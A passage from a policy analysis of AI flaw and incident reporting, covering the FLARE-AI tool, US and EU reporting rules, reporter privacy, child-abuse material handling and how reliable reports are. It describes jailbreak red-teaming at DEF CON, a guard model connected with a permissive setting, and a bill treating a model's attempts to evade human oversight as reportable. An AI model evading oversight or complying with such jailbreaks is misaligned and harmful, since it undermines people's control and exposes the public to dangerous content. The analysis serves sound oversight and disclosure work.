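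Under the substitute text before the U.S. House of Representatives, NIST would first bring companies, academics, nonprofits and agencies together to agree on definitions of nine terms, including "hazard", "failure", "accident" and "catastrophe". NIST would also support technical standards, ways to rate severity, methods for detecting flaws, and norms for when to make a flaw public. It would then build a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could have a university or research institution run it. Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, appears eligible.

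The bill would require less for incidents. NIST would convene people to consider whether voluntary incident tracking is useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years, but it would not have to set up a tracking system.

The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross describes the programme as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. But the bill itself doesn't restrict who may report, and it would require NIST to assess how academics, nonprofits and civil society groups could share what they find. If the bill passes and the database takes reports only from developers, it won't help the outsiders FLARE-AI is meant to help.

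The House Science Committee's record lists the vote on H.R. 9333 as 29–0, though some accounts give it as 35–0. The record lists 35–0 for the next bill, H.R. 9334, on the AI workforce, which probably explains the mistake. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* gives no totals, but it places H.R. 9333 between two bills that also passed 29–0.

The committee's approval sent the bill to the full House. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A forerunner from the 2024 session passed the same committee but never became law. Dark Reading's *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database* reported at the time that NIST had paused updates to its existing database of software vulnerabilities. A programme manager attributed the pause to budget cuts, flat staffing and a growing number of emails.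 Ross acknowledged "significant funding and scaling challenges". The 2026 bill provides no money for the new work either.

#### Moran's mandatory reports

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require reports from developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as a risk to national security or public safety. Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred, and sooner if serious harm is imminent. The penalty would be up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

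Despite its title, much of the bill covers what models can do, whether or not an incident has happened. Developers would have to report capabilities that could materially help people make chemical or biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They would also have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, thefts of its weights, and signs that it can greatly speed up AI research without prompting. Near misses would count too when only luck or someone outside the company prevented the harm. A jailbreak that gets instructions for a dangerous chemical might therefore be reportable even if no one has misused it. A biased hiring model or a chatbot that flatters its users would not be reportable unless the department added such cases by regulation and tied them to serious harm to public safety or national security.

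The bill doesn't give outsiders their own reporting channel. Their reports could still start the seven-day period, because a credible message from a researcher may give a developer reason to believe that something reportable has happened.

Outside reports could also be useful to regulators under Moran's bill, which would prevent any level of government from using a developer's report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for breaches of the reporting rules. Agencies could still use the report to respond to a danger, and the developer could still be liable on the basis of information obtained independently. A researcher's original flaw report would be independent in this sense, so an agency that received it directly could act on facts that it couldn't use when they came from the company.

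H.R. 9333 would collect information on more kinds of flaw than Moran's bill, but it would not give anyone the power to demand a fix, because NIST sets standards and cannot punish AI companies. Moran's bill would make reporting mandatory. The two bills could operate together. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels, and the difference between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies.

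### Gold Eagle

The federal government already has one new channel for reports, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it is expected to involve CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies, and to serve open-source software and American critical infrastructure.

The programme exists because AI models now find so many vulnerabilities in ordinary software that its maintainers can't keep up. It could therefore help with a bug in the open-source code that connects a model to a company's files, but it has no evident role in handling a jailbreak. It is also not a regulator, so sending it a vulnerability does not by itself meet a company's duties to California or the AI Office.

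### One jailbreak under two sets of rules

In the earlier example, a jailbreak gets instructions for a dangerous chemical out of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody has been hurt when the researcher first reports it, and the developers don't have to tell the AI Office under the EU code or California's Office of Emergency Services.

Suppose someone uses the jailbreak on one company's model, follows the instructions and seriously injures a neighbour. The EU code covers serious harm to even one person's health, so the company has 15 days to report the injury after learning that its model was involved. In California, one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the company probably doesn't have to report it.

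If the chemical instead seriously injures 60 people, both sets of rules are likely to apply, but they require different facts. The table compares those facts with what the researcher's original FLARE-AI report could supply.

| Fact | FLARE-AI report | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Description of the flaw | Chain of events that led to the harm | Short, plain statement |
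| When | Time of the report | Start and end of the incident | Date of the incident |
| The model's role | Affected system | The model, and evidence of its involvement | Whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model |
| Who was harmed | Groups affected and type of harm | The harm and its victims | No separate item |
| Why it counts | Policy the flaw may violate | No separate item | Reasons it meets the legal definition |
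| Cause | The reporter's best guess | Root cause analysis | Not required |
| Response | None | Measures taken or planned, and recommendations to the authorities | Not required |

California's form is short, but its question about the legal definition could be hard to answer. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so the company would have to decide whether its model gave the attacker anything that public sources couldn't. The EU code requires much more investigation. Only the company can supply the root cause and its own response, and establishing them may take weeks, so the code allows updates after the first report.

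The researcher's report is most useful for the causal analysis, because it shows how to reproduce the jailbreak. It can't include the dates and victims of an attack that happened after it was written. Software could copy the model's name and the description into either form, but someone at the company would have to write most of the rest.

The example also shows a gap in incident reporting for transferable flaws. The attacker used one company's model, so only that company has an incident to report. The AI Office would be well placed to warn or question the other two companies, whose models have the same flaw. But it would learn about them only if the first company knew of the wider problem and mentioned it, or if the researcher also sent the original report to the office.

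### What a shared format could and couldn't do

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework intended to make official reports comparable. Its 29 criteria, 7 of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. Governments can adopt these criteria and add others that their own laws require. The European Commission says it wants its approach to serious incidents to align with the framework, so the reports that companies must file by law may include some of the OECD's criteria.

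Longpre and colleagues mention efforts on the same problem at two standards bodies, the international ISO and the European ETSI. ISO is developing its standard, ISO/IEC 25870, with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract made it binding. Even then, following it would not by itself give a company the legal benefits that the AI Act attaches to European standards, which the EU has to request and recognise separately.

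With a shared format, a company would not have to describe the same event differently for regulators in the European Union, California and New York. Regulators could compare reports more easily and might notice when several companies had described the same flaw. FLARE-AI could also export its reports in that format, since its developers designed the fields to be extended.

But the format doesn't determine whether an event is reportable. In the jailbreak example, the neighbour's injury is a serious incident in the EU but probably isn't reportable in California, even though a common field for "harm to health" would contain the same answer in both places. The deadlines and recipients would also still differ. An outsider's report in the official format would still be voluntary, and the authority that received it would have no more obligation to act on it than before.

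## Personal data, illegal content and unfixed flaws in reports

A flaw report can itself cause harm. It may identify the reporter or anyone who appears in an attached chat log. It may contain material that is illegal to possess, or explain how to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Personal data, illegal content and unfixed flaws need different protections. Removing the names from a jailbreak report leaves it just as useful to an attacker. An embargo hides the jailbreak from the public for a while, but it doesn't help a patient whose medical history four organisations have already received. Neither measure makes it legal to pass on a sexual image of a child.

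### Which safeguards are in operation

Longpre and colleagues describe six main safeguards, three of them in one sentence of the technical appendix. The table compares each description with the other published evidence.

| Safeguard | Description in the paper | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless operation | Reporters can create and download a report without the server storing it | The launch announcement doesn't mention it |
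| Optional contact details | Reporters can leave them out | The sample report, probably from a prototype, has an email address |
| Hashed identifiers | A one-way code stands in for the reporter's identity | The sample has no such code |
| Scanning for personal data | Automatic, in free-text fields | No example or error rate |
| Different detail for different recipients | Databases get public information, developers get full technical details | The sample has a field for the full raw report, but its contents are left out |
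| Block on child sexual abuse material | An early question diverts these reports | The launch announcement confirms it |

The description of the working demo by Zhu and colleagues includes only one of the safeguards, the block on child sexual abuse material. Varying the level of detail depends on the delivery of reports, which the team was still building, so that safeguard was probably not fully working in July 2026. Checking the code could confirm this, but shortly before the launch the Hugging Face page of Longpre and colleagues had only an old prototype. People who would be at risk if identified should check the live site's code and privacy notice before they enter a name.

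Other organisations' privacy notices suggest what to look for in one for FLARE-AI. The AI Risk Database's *Privacy Policy*, on a MITRE website, lists the name, email address and GitHub username that the database may collect from people who sign in through GitHub. Mozilla has a separate notice for its 0DIN bounty programme. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has a *Privacy Notice* that covers the exchange of safety information as well as the forum's website. A complete notice for FLARE-AI would also cover server logs and the email service that delivers reports, since either could keep data that the form doesn't save.

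A "stateless" tool may still hold some data. The prototype used Streamlit, a toolkit in which a program on the server handles whatever visitors type, so the server had to keep the answers in memory for a while, even if it saved nothing afterwards. The current site may work differently. Zhu and colleagues also want incoming reports to be "monitored and delivered", and monitoring would be hard without some record of each delivery.

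### How anonymous a reporter can be

Leaving the contact fields blank hides a reporter fairly well from databases and coordinators, but much less well from the developer. Engineers can use the optional session identifier to find the conversation in their logs and, if the reporter was logged in, the account and perhaps a payment card. Omitting the identifier may not help, because a report usually quotes the prompt, and engineers can search the logs for it. Screenshots can also show a username. A researcher who fears losing an account therefore needs a safe harbour from the company more than a blank contact field.

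The paper proposes a hashed identifier for people who identify themselves. A hash function always turns the same input into the same code, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the code to the input. A recipient could therefore see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it was.

An attacker can recover a hashed email address by guessing. They hash each address on a list of likely ones until a result matches the code in the report. With a common hash function such as SHA-256, an ordinary laptop can check the addresses of 10,000 AI security workers in under a second. Combining 5,000 first names with 100,000 surnames at one email provider gives 500 million addresses, which a single modern graphics card can check in about a second.

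Longpre and colleagues don't name the hash function or say whether the software adds anything to the address before hashing it, so the claim that this attack would work on FLARE-AI is an inference. Adding a different random number, called a salt, to each address would prevent attackers from using one precomputed list on every report, but anyone who could see the salt could still test guesses. Hashing with a secret key would stop outsiders from testing guesses, but the operator would have to protect the key. A random code for each report is safest because it isn't derived from the address, but it can't show that two reports came from the same person.

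Hashing a reporter's address doesn't help if the file also contains the address itself, as the sample's author field does. That address is a placeholder, so the sample is weak evidence of what the current form sends. But reporters who want a reply have to give someone a readable address, so hashing can protect them only from recipients who don't need to contact them.

### Redaction and the embedded raw report

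Other people's names mostly appear in descriptions and attached files. The paper doesn't explain whether the scanner masks personal data, warns the reporter or stops the report. It mentions scanning only free-text fields, but a long chat log is likely to be an attachment.

Scanners usually find email addresses and phone numbers because these follow patterns. They have more trouble with a phrase like "the only midwife on the island", which identifies someone without naming her. Scanners can also remove evidence that a report needs. When GPT-3.5 leaked phone numbers from its training data, the numbers were part of the proof. A reporter could mask most of the digits and explain how to reproduce the leak, but software can't easily judge when that is enough proof.

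Giving recipients different levels of detail would help with personal data and is also the main protection for unfixed flaws. For example, AVID could learn that a jailbreak affects three companies' models, while only the companies received the prompt. However, each JSON-LD file includes a plain JSON copy that, according to the paper, contains all the information collected, so redacting the rest of the file would not hide it. If AVID and Anthropic got the same file, AVID would have the working jailbreak and any contact details the reporter had given.

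The sample abbreviates the embedded report, so its contents are inferred from that description. The software could avoid the problem by making a separate file for each recipient and building the embedded copy from the redacted fields. That wouldn't protect files that reporters themselves send, which is how most organisations would receive reports at the demo stage. Offering separate full and public downloads would help with those files.

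According to the paper, all communications will also use TLS 1.3, a standard that encrypts data in transit. This is hard to guarantee for reports sent by email, because the recipient's mail server may support only older encryption or none. TLS doesn't protect a report once it reaches an inbox.

### One chat log under EU data protection law

In the earlier example, a chatbot persuaded a man to stop taking his medicine, and his sister reported it while he was in intensive care. Suppose they live in Germany and the chatbot is part of a health app. She uses FLARE-AI to send the conversation to the model's American developer and to AVID. She then emails the downloaded file to the German company behind the app and to the EU's AI Office.

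The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Each recipient of a report decides what to do with it, so each is probably the controller of its own copy. The table is an inference from the general rules, because the FLARE-AI paper does not analyze the GDPR.

| Who holds the copy | Likely legal basis | If the man asks for erasure |
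|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legitimate interest in fixing the flaw; legal obligation for anything it must report to the AI Office | It may keep what it needs for that obligation or for legal claims |
| App company | Legitimate interest in protecting its users | It may keep what it needs for legal claims |
| AVID, if the GDPR applies to it | Legitimate interest in research on AI failures | It should normally delete the data, unless that would seriously impair the research |
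| AI Office | Its public task of supervising AI, under a parallel law for EU institutions | It may keep what it needs for that task |

The conversation also reveals details about the man's health. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a further exception applies. His explicit consent would be the clearest exception, but he may be unable to give it while in intensive care. The developer and the app company might rely on the exception for legal claims if a lawsuit is likely. AVID is in a weaker position, because the exceptions for research and substantial public interest need a basis in EU or national law. The sister can avoid much of this difficulty by removing his name and other identifying details before she sends the log. A session identifier would still let the developer trace the conversation to him.

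The sister may have no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. A professional researcher who reported other people's conversations couldn't rely on that exemption. FLARE-AI's operator may have duties even if it stores nothing, because collecting and transmitting data both count as processing. The operator also chooses the questions and suggests the recipients, so it looks more like a controller than a messenger. The duties of American organisations such as AVID depend largely on whether they offer a service to people in the EU.

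A hashed address may still be personal data under the GDPR. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means to identify the person. A recipient that could find the sister's address by hashing guesses until one matched would probably still hold personal data.

The stateless design makes erasure harder. A controller that erases personal data must normally inform every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. FLARE-AI would have no report to erase and, without a delivery log, no list of recipients to inform. The man would have to ask his sister where she sent the report and then write to all four organisations.

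AVID's copy would be especially hard to remove if AVID had published it. AVID uses GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of files, and VulnCheck indexes AVID's records in its own collection. Under the GDPR, AVID would have to take reasonable steps to tell others using the published data about the erasure request, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

#### Transfers to the United States

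The GDPR's restriction on transferring personal data out of the EU applies to senders that are subject to the regulation. If the household exemption covers the sister, she isn't making a restricted transfer. A researcher at a German university who sent the same log would need a legal route for each American recipient.

Since 2023 the EU has allowed transfers to American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Most nonprofits and universities can't join, because the US agencies that enforce the framework have no jurisdiction over them. To send the data to AVID or CERT/CC, the German university would probably need standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the European Commission, or a narrow exception such as the man's explicit consent. Ticking a recipient on a form doesn't provide either of these. European researchers who expect to report many chat logs should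 arrange the contracts in advance or remove the personal data.

### Child sexual abuse material

Longpre and colleagues describe child sexual abuse material as a strict-liability case, in which even possessing the evidence may be illegal. A researcher's good intentions may be no defence. If FLARE-AI accepted such an image and sent it to four organisations, it would spread the material and could expose its operator and every recipient to prosecution.

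AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) shows how these cases can arise. The organisation monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face and found that 73% were sexual, and it put the share that targeted a minor at 6.7%. Hugging Face is a FLARE-AI partner, so a researcher who found a tool of this kind might think to report it through FLARE-AI.

Reporters who say that a flaw involves child sexual abuse material are directed to specialist authorities. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, a central reporting system. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, online platforms must report any such material they become aware of. NCMEC tries to locate the people who sent and received the material, may try to find the victim, and passes the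 report to the police.

FLARE-AI's block depends on reporters answering the first question correctly. Child safety experts wanted warnings to appear again when reporters chose a type of harm, and the final design shows them for sexualisation, harms to children and human rights. Developers also wanted reporters to confirm at the end that they had attached no sensitive material, but the paper's list of major changes doesn't include this. The paper is also inconsistent about the block. It describes blocking these reports entirely, but its routing rules include NCMEC as a destination. The launch announcement supports a complete block, since it describes refusing the material and sending the reporter to the authorities.

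With a complete block, the developer may not learn that its model produces such images. The police can look for an offender, but the developer has to repair the model. A CyberTipline report may also do little to identify an AI flaw. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the form's "Generative AI" checkbox to mean different things. Amazon alone filed hundreds of thousands of reports with a generative AI component in the first half of 2025.

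The child safety experts proposed that reporters send the prompts and images to NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that also handles such reports, and send a separate report without the sensitive material through FLARE-AI. Some experts suggested limiting or removing the free-text boxes in the second report, so that it would contain little more than a warning and the model's name.

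Such a warning would give engineers little help in reproducing the failure, and the law may limit what they can test. But they would know to check their filters and training data, and the warning could also reach other companies that use the same model. This seems better than telling them nothing, provided the form accepts no files or free text. Zhu and colleagues mention only the referral to authorities, so the second track doesn't appear to be part of the demo. Google's bounty programme already directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content, so they have another way to report this kind of flaw in a Google model.

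### Central storage or none

The stateless design avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws, which would attract attackers. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel proposed earlier would need to keep the reports, or at least detailed records of them.

Doing without a central store removes only one copy of a report, because the recipients keep theirs. Carnegie Mellon University says that experts review FLARE-AI reports once they arrive in VINCE, so CERT/CC presumably stores them there. As an illustration, if each organisation had an independent 2% chance of leaking its reports in a given year, the chance that at least one of four recipients leaked a particular report would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Adding a central store as a fifth holder would raise it to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

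FLARE-AI's stateless design reduces the risk only modestly for a single report. The larger benefit is that no single break-in can expose every unfixed flaw reported through the tool, although a large developer's inbox could still contain many of them.

A central store would have advantages too. Its operator could pass on corrections and erasure requests, find out who had received a leaked report, and notice similar flaws in different companies' models. The first two tasks need only a log of report numbers, recipients and dates, which the operator could delete some time after each case closes. Even this log would need protection, because it would show which companies had unfixed flaws.

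FLARE-AI could also encrypt each report in the reporter's browser so that only the chosen recipients could open it. The server could then hold the encrypted file for later delivery, and its operator couldn't read it. The scan for personal data would have to run in the browser too. This design, with a short-lived log, looks like a better compromise than storing everything or nothing, but Longpre and colleagues don't propose it.

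### When agencies can withhold a report

Sending a report to a government agency creates a further risk, because the public can request the agency's records. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The exemption appears to cover reports submitted by outsiders as well as by companies, because it applies to reports made under the section that creates the public's reporting channel. It would not cover a report about a biased hiring model, so the state would need another reason to withhold that report.

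The state can still share exempt reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include the reporter's privacy. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can ignore those from the public, so an outsider could submit sensitive details that nobody at the office reads.

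The substitute text of the federal bill H.R. 9333, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, has no comparable protection. It contains no confidentiality rule for the bill's national database of AI flaws and doesn't exempt the database from the Freedom of Information Act. Unless Congress added an exemption, NIST would have to rely on the Act's existing exemptions to withhold records. These cover, among other things, classified records, confidential commercial information, records protected by other laws, and information whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy.

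The privacy exemption would usually protect the sister's email address and her brother's medical details. A researcher's working jailbreak would be harder to withhold, since it isn't obviously commercial information. Agencies once withheld records that could help people break the law by reading another exemption broadly, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). If a university ran the database, as the bill allows, the Act might not apply, because it covers the records of federal agencies.

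The EU's AI Office can refuse requests for documents in order to protect privacy, commercial interests or investigations, and the AI Act requires it to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains through its work. Researchers who contact an agency with weaker protections can describe the flaw but withhold the working prompt until the agency explains how it would handle the prompt.

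## How reliable the reports are

Before deciding what to keep secret or whom to warn, an organisation that receives a flaw report has to judge whether the reported event happened, whether anyone else can reproduce it, whether it is a flaw, and how serious it is.

These questions can have different answers. A screenshot may show a real conversation that nobody can reproduce. A chatbot may write an insulting poem whenever a user asks for one, but its developer may never have promised that it wouldn't. FLARE-AI collects evidence on all four questions and leaves recipients to judge the answers.

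| Question | Evidence FLARE-AI's form asks for | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Description, files, session identifier | The company's logs |
| Can someone reproduce it? | Steps to reproduce, statistical evidence | Repeated trials on the same version |
| Is it a flaw? | The policy it may violate | The developer's documentation, and often an argument about what it implies |
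| How serious is it? | Severity for individuals and society, prevalence | Expert judgement, and data on how many people are affected |

Editors at incident databases and staff at CERT/CC independently check reports, but only the company running the model has the logs and knows which version produced the reported reply.

### What one transcript proves

If a reporter sends the same prompt to a chatbot 20 times and gets three harmful replies, the observed rate is 15%. But with so few tries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the flaw could be fairly rare or could affect a third of the replies.

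An engineer at the company then tries the prompt ten times. If the prompt produces a harmful reply at a rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 15%, the engineer will see no harmful replies about 20% of the time. At 5%, this rises to about 60%, and the engineer may close a valid report.

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of seeing none in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
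|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1% | 7 |
| 15% | 20% | 19 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A single transcript of a harmful reply is weaker evidence than a report of three harmful replies in 20 tries, because it doesn't show whether the reporter got the reply on the first try or the five-hundredth.

Even a report with a full count can mislead if the reporter picked the most striking result. If a model gives harmful replies 5% of the time to each of ten prompts, and a reporter tries each prompt 20 times, there is a 54% chance that at least one prompt will produce three or more harmful replies. A report on that prompt alone would make the problem look at least three times as common as it is. Recipients therefore need to know how many other prompts the reporter tried.

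Companies can reduce the work of checking reports by accepting only flaws that occur at some minimum rate. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific problems, and it accepts attacks that hijack an AI agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. Engineers can check such attacks quickly, since one that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that the threshold is far too high because a rare failure can still do serious damage. The objection is strongest for attacks that reach many people. For example, a malicious web page that hijacks 5% of the agents that read it will hijack 500 if 10,000 read it. OpenAI could accept lower rates and ask reporters for more trials, though some would then give up.

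### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, the DEF CON hacking conference hosted a public test of how to judge AI flaw reports. The Allen Institute for AI provided its language model, OLMo, and WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful prompts and replies. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

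Participants had to show that the system fell short of its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims it couldn't meet. The judges looked at whether the problem mattered, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation. They wanted a body of evidence for a systematic failure, because one bad answer might fall within the expected error rate.

Longpre and colleagues later described the submissions as "statistically valid reports", but McGregor and colleagues mention no minimum sample size or significance level. The panel's members came from the Allen Institute, which built OLMo, and the UL Research Institutes, which worked on OLMo's safety programme, although Longpre and colleagues call the panel independent. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with the panel, so participants had some help if they disagreed with a decision.

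McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted, but the prize money gives a rough idea. If the organisers paid only the $50 and $500 bounties and the single $1,000 bonus that the paper mentions, they paid between 20 and 110 bounties, so the acceptance rate could have been from about 10% to 55%.

The panel sent most reports back at the first check. The most common problem was that a participant had shown one example of a failure that the developers already knew about. Many participants were used to software security, where a single working exploit is enough. To keep them interested, the panel began paying $50 for a good single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. But participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 payments, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. Both the original rule and the change frustrated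 one security engineer, but he kept going, learned to gather systematic evidence and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo with a more permissive setting than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Many reports therefore reflected this setup, which participants couldn't see. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see how the parts of a system are connected either.

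The software also gave participants no way to label replies as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scores it offered instead caused more confusion than they resolved. But it recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks of these records showed that some reports made claims their own data contradicted.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation had implied that the model was suitable for legal advice, so the panel accepted the report and changed the documentation. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to stop responsible users from relying on the model for legal work. It wouldn't protect people who never read the documentation, and the model could presumably still give the same advice.

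Some later programmes narrow the judges' task by defining success in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of a fixed set of biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. OpenAI's broader Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek gives its top reward as $7,500, for severe problems that reporters can reproduce consistently. Such rules make decisions faster and more predictable, but a fixed set of questions can only test for harms the company has already thought of.

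### When AI writes the reports

The DEF CON panel had trouble with 200 reports. Open-source software projects have had to deal with far more, and their experience shows what may happen when people use AI to find and report problems.

Curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations and a small group of maintainers. It offered bug bounties from 2019 until 31 January 2026. Its lead developer, Stenberg, ended them to reduce what he called "terror reporting" (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). Many submissions were AI-generated and described vulnerabilities that didn't exist. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames the bounty for encouraging people to invent problems.

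Stenberg had tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that he added a question about AI use to the form, but reporters answered honestly only three or four times. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

Curl started taking reports through HackerOne again in March, without paying for them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before the wave of AI-written reports. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI models are probably the main reason. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. Infosecurity Magazine also dates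 the change to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to models that were much better at finding vulnerabilities.

Good reports still take time to read. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) said the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Curl's maintainers were so tired that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

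In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the service as sending unreviewed, AI-written reports to projects that have signed up. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found that 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but they counted only five as vulnerabilities and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the last was wrong and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

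The scanner was right that a problem existed in 91% of the 45 reports, but only 11% described a flaw of the kind that matters, so a recipient needs to check these two things separately. The 11% figure also depends on curl's standards, which the maintainers had recently tightened, partly because they couldn't keep up. Severity is a matter of judgement too, and reporters tend to overstate it. Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate a problem.

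#### How much of this applies to AI flaws

AI can produce jailbreaks and reports about them as easily as it produces software bug reports. The $50 bounties at DEF CON created the same incentive as curl's bounty, on a smaller scale. FLARE-AI could add to reviewers' work by making it easy to send each report to several organisations. If a hundred poor reports each went to five recipients, reviewers would have 500 to read.

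An AI flaw can also be harder to check than a software bug. Stenberg says that AI-written bug reports now often include a good reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the bug. If it works, the maintainers can usually see the problem immediately. An engineer checking a jailbreak may need to run it dozens of times and decide whether each reply is harmful. At DEF CON, that decision sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, or on the laws and customs of the user's country.

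Large AI companies have more staff and money than curl, and they can use their own models to sort reports. Small teams that publish open models are in much the same position as curl's maintainers. The software projects' experience is a good reason to prepare for a flood of reports, but it doesn't show what share of AI flaw reports will be valid.

### Duplicates and false reports

When many people use the same AI tools, they find the same problems. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Duplicates can also arrive months apart. The security company AISLE reported a vulnerability to OpenSSL on 6 January 2026, and an Anthropic researcher independently reported the same one 63 days later, so OpenSSL's official notice credits both.

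OpenSSL could match the two reports because it had kept the first. FLARE-AI can't match reports because it keeps no copies, and each recipient can check a new report only against the ones it holds.

Security researchers whom Longpre's team consulted warned that reports with small differences in the prompt or reply could flood the system. They suggested semantic similarity matching, in which software converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. This can catch a reworded jailbreak that a search for identical text would miss. It can still miss duplicates, because prompts that look unrelated may exploit the same weakness. It can also group different flaws together when nearly identical descriptions concern different models or filters. A person should therefore confirm important matches.

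Recipients should group duplicate reports rather than delete them, and record how many there are and how each person found the flaw. A second report of a software bug often adds little, but ten people independently getting the same dangerous advice from a chatbot is evidence that the problem is widespread. Ten reports from people who ran the same scanning tool are much weaker evidence.

Some reports will be false. Anyone can edit the text of a conversation before taking a screenshot, or leave out an earlier message that told the chatbot to play a villain. Only the developer can check such a report against its logs. Someone might also file false reports to damage a competitor or waste its engineers' time. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the delivery system if it lacks proper access controls, and that anonymous reporting makes claims harder to verify.

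Most wrong reports are probably honest mistakes. A user may misidentify the model that answered, or may not know that its maker already documents the error. FLARE-AI's standard fields help with the first mistake, and its links to company policies help a little with the second, but a carefully completed form can make a weak claim look stronger than it is.

### Why counts of reports don't measure harm

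The number of reports about a system depends on three things: how many people use it, how often it harms them, and what share of the people harmed send a report. In simplified form:

reports = users × rate of harm × share of harmed people who report

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 applicants at each of two companies. The first company links to a complaint form in its rejection letters, and 20 applicants complain. The second doesn't, and only five complain. The harm is the same at both companies, but the complaint counts make it look four times as great at the first.

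Developers usually know how many users they have, but probably no one knows what share of harmed people report the harm. That share can vary with people's language, free time, trust in the company and awareness that a reporting form exists. If FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, the number of reports may rise even while AI systems get safer. The number also depends on how hard researchers look for flaws.

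*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Velázquez, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and recommends recording whether future cases come from journalists, regulators, platforms or schools. This would show which harms are reported through each channel. A flaw report could easily include this information, though it wouldn't reveal unreported cases.

### Learning from many reports together

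*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the public's reports to evaluate AI systems after release. Under the proposal, people report their experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the AI system, or an outsider such as a regulator or nonprofit.

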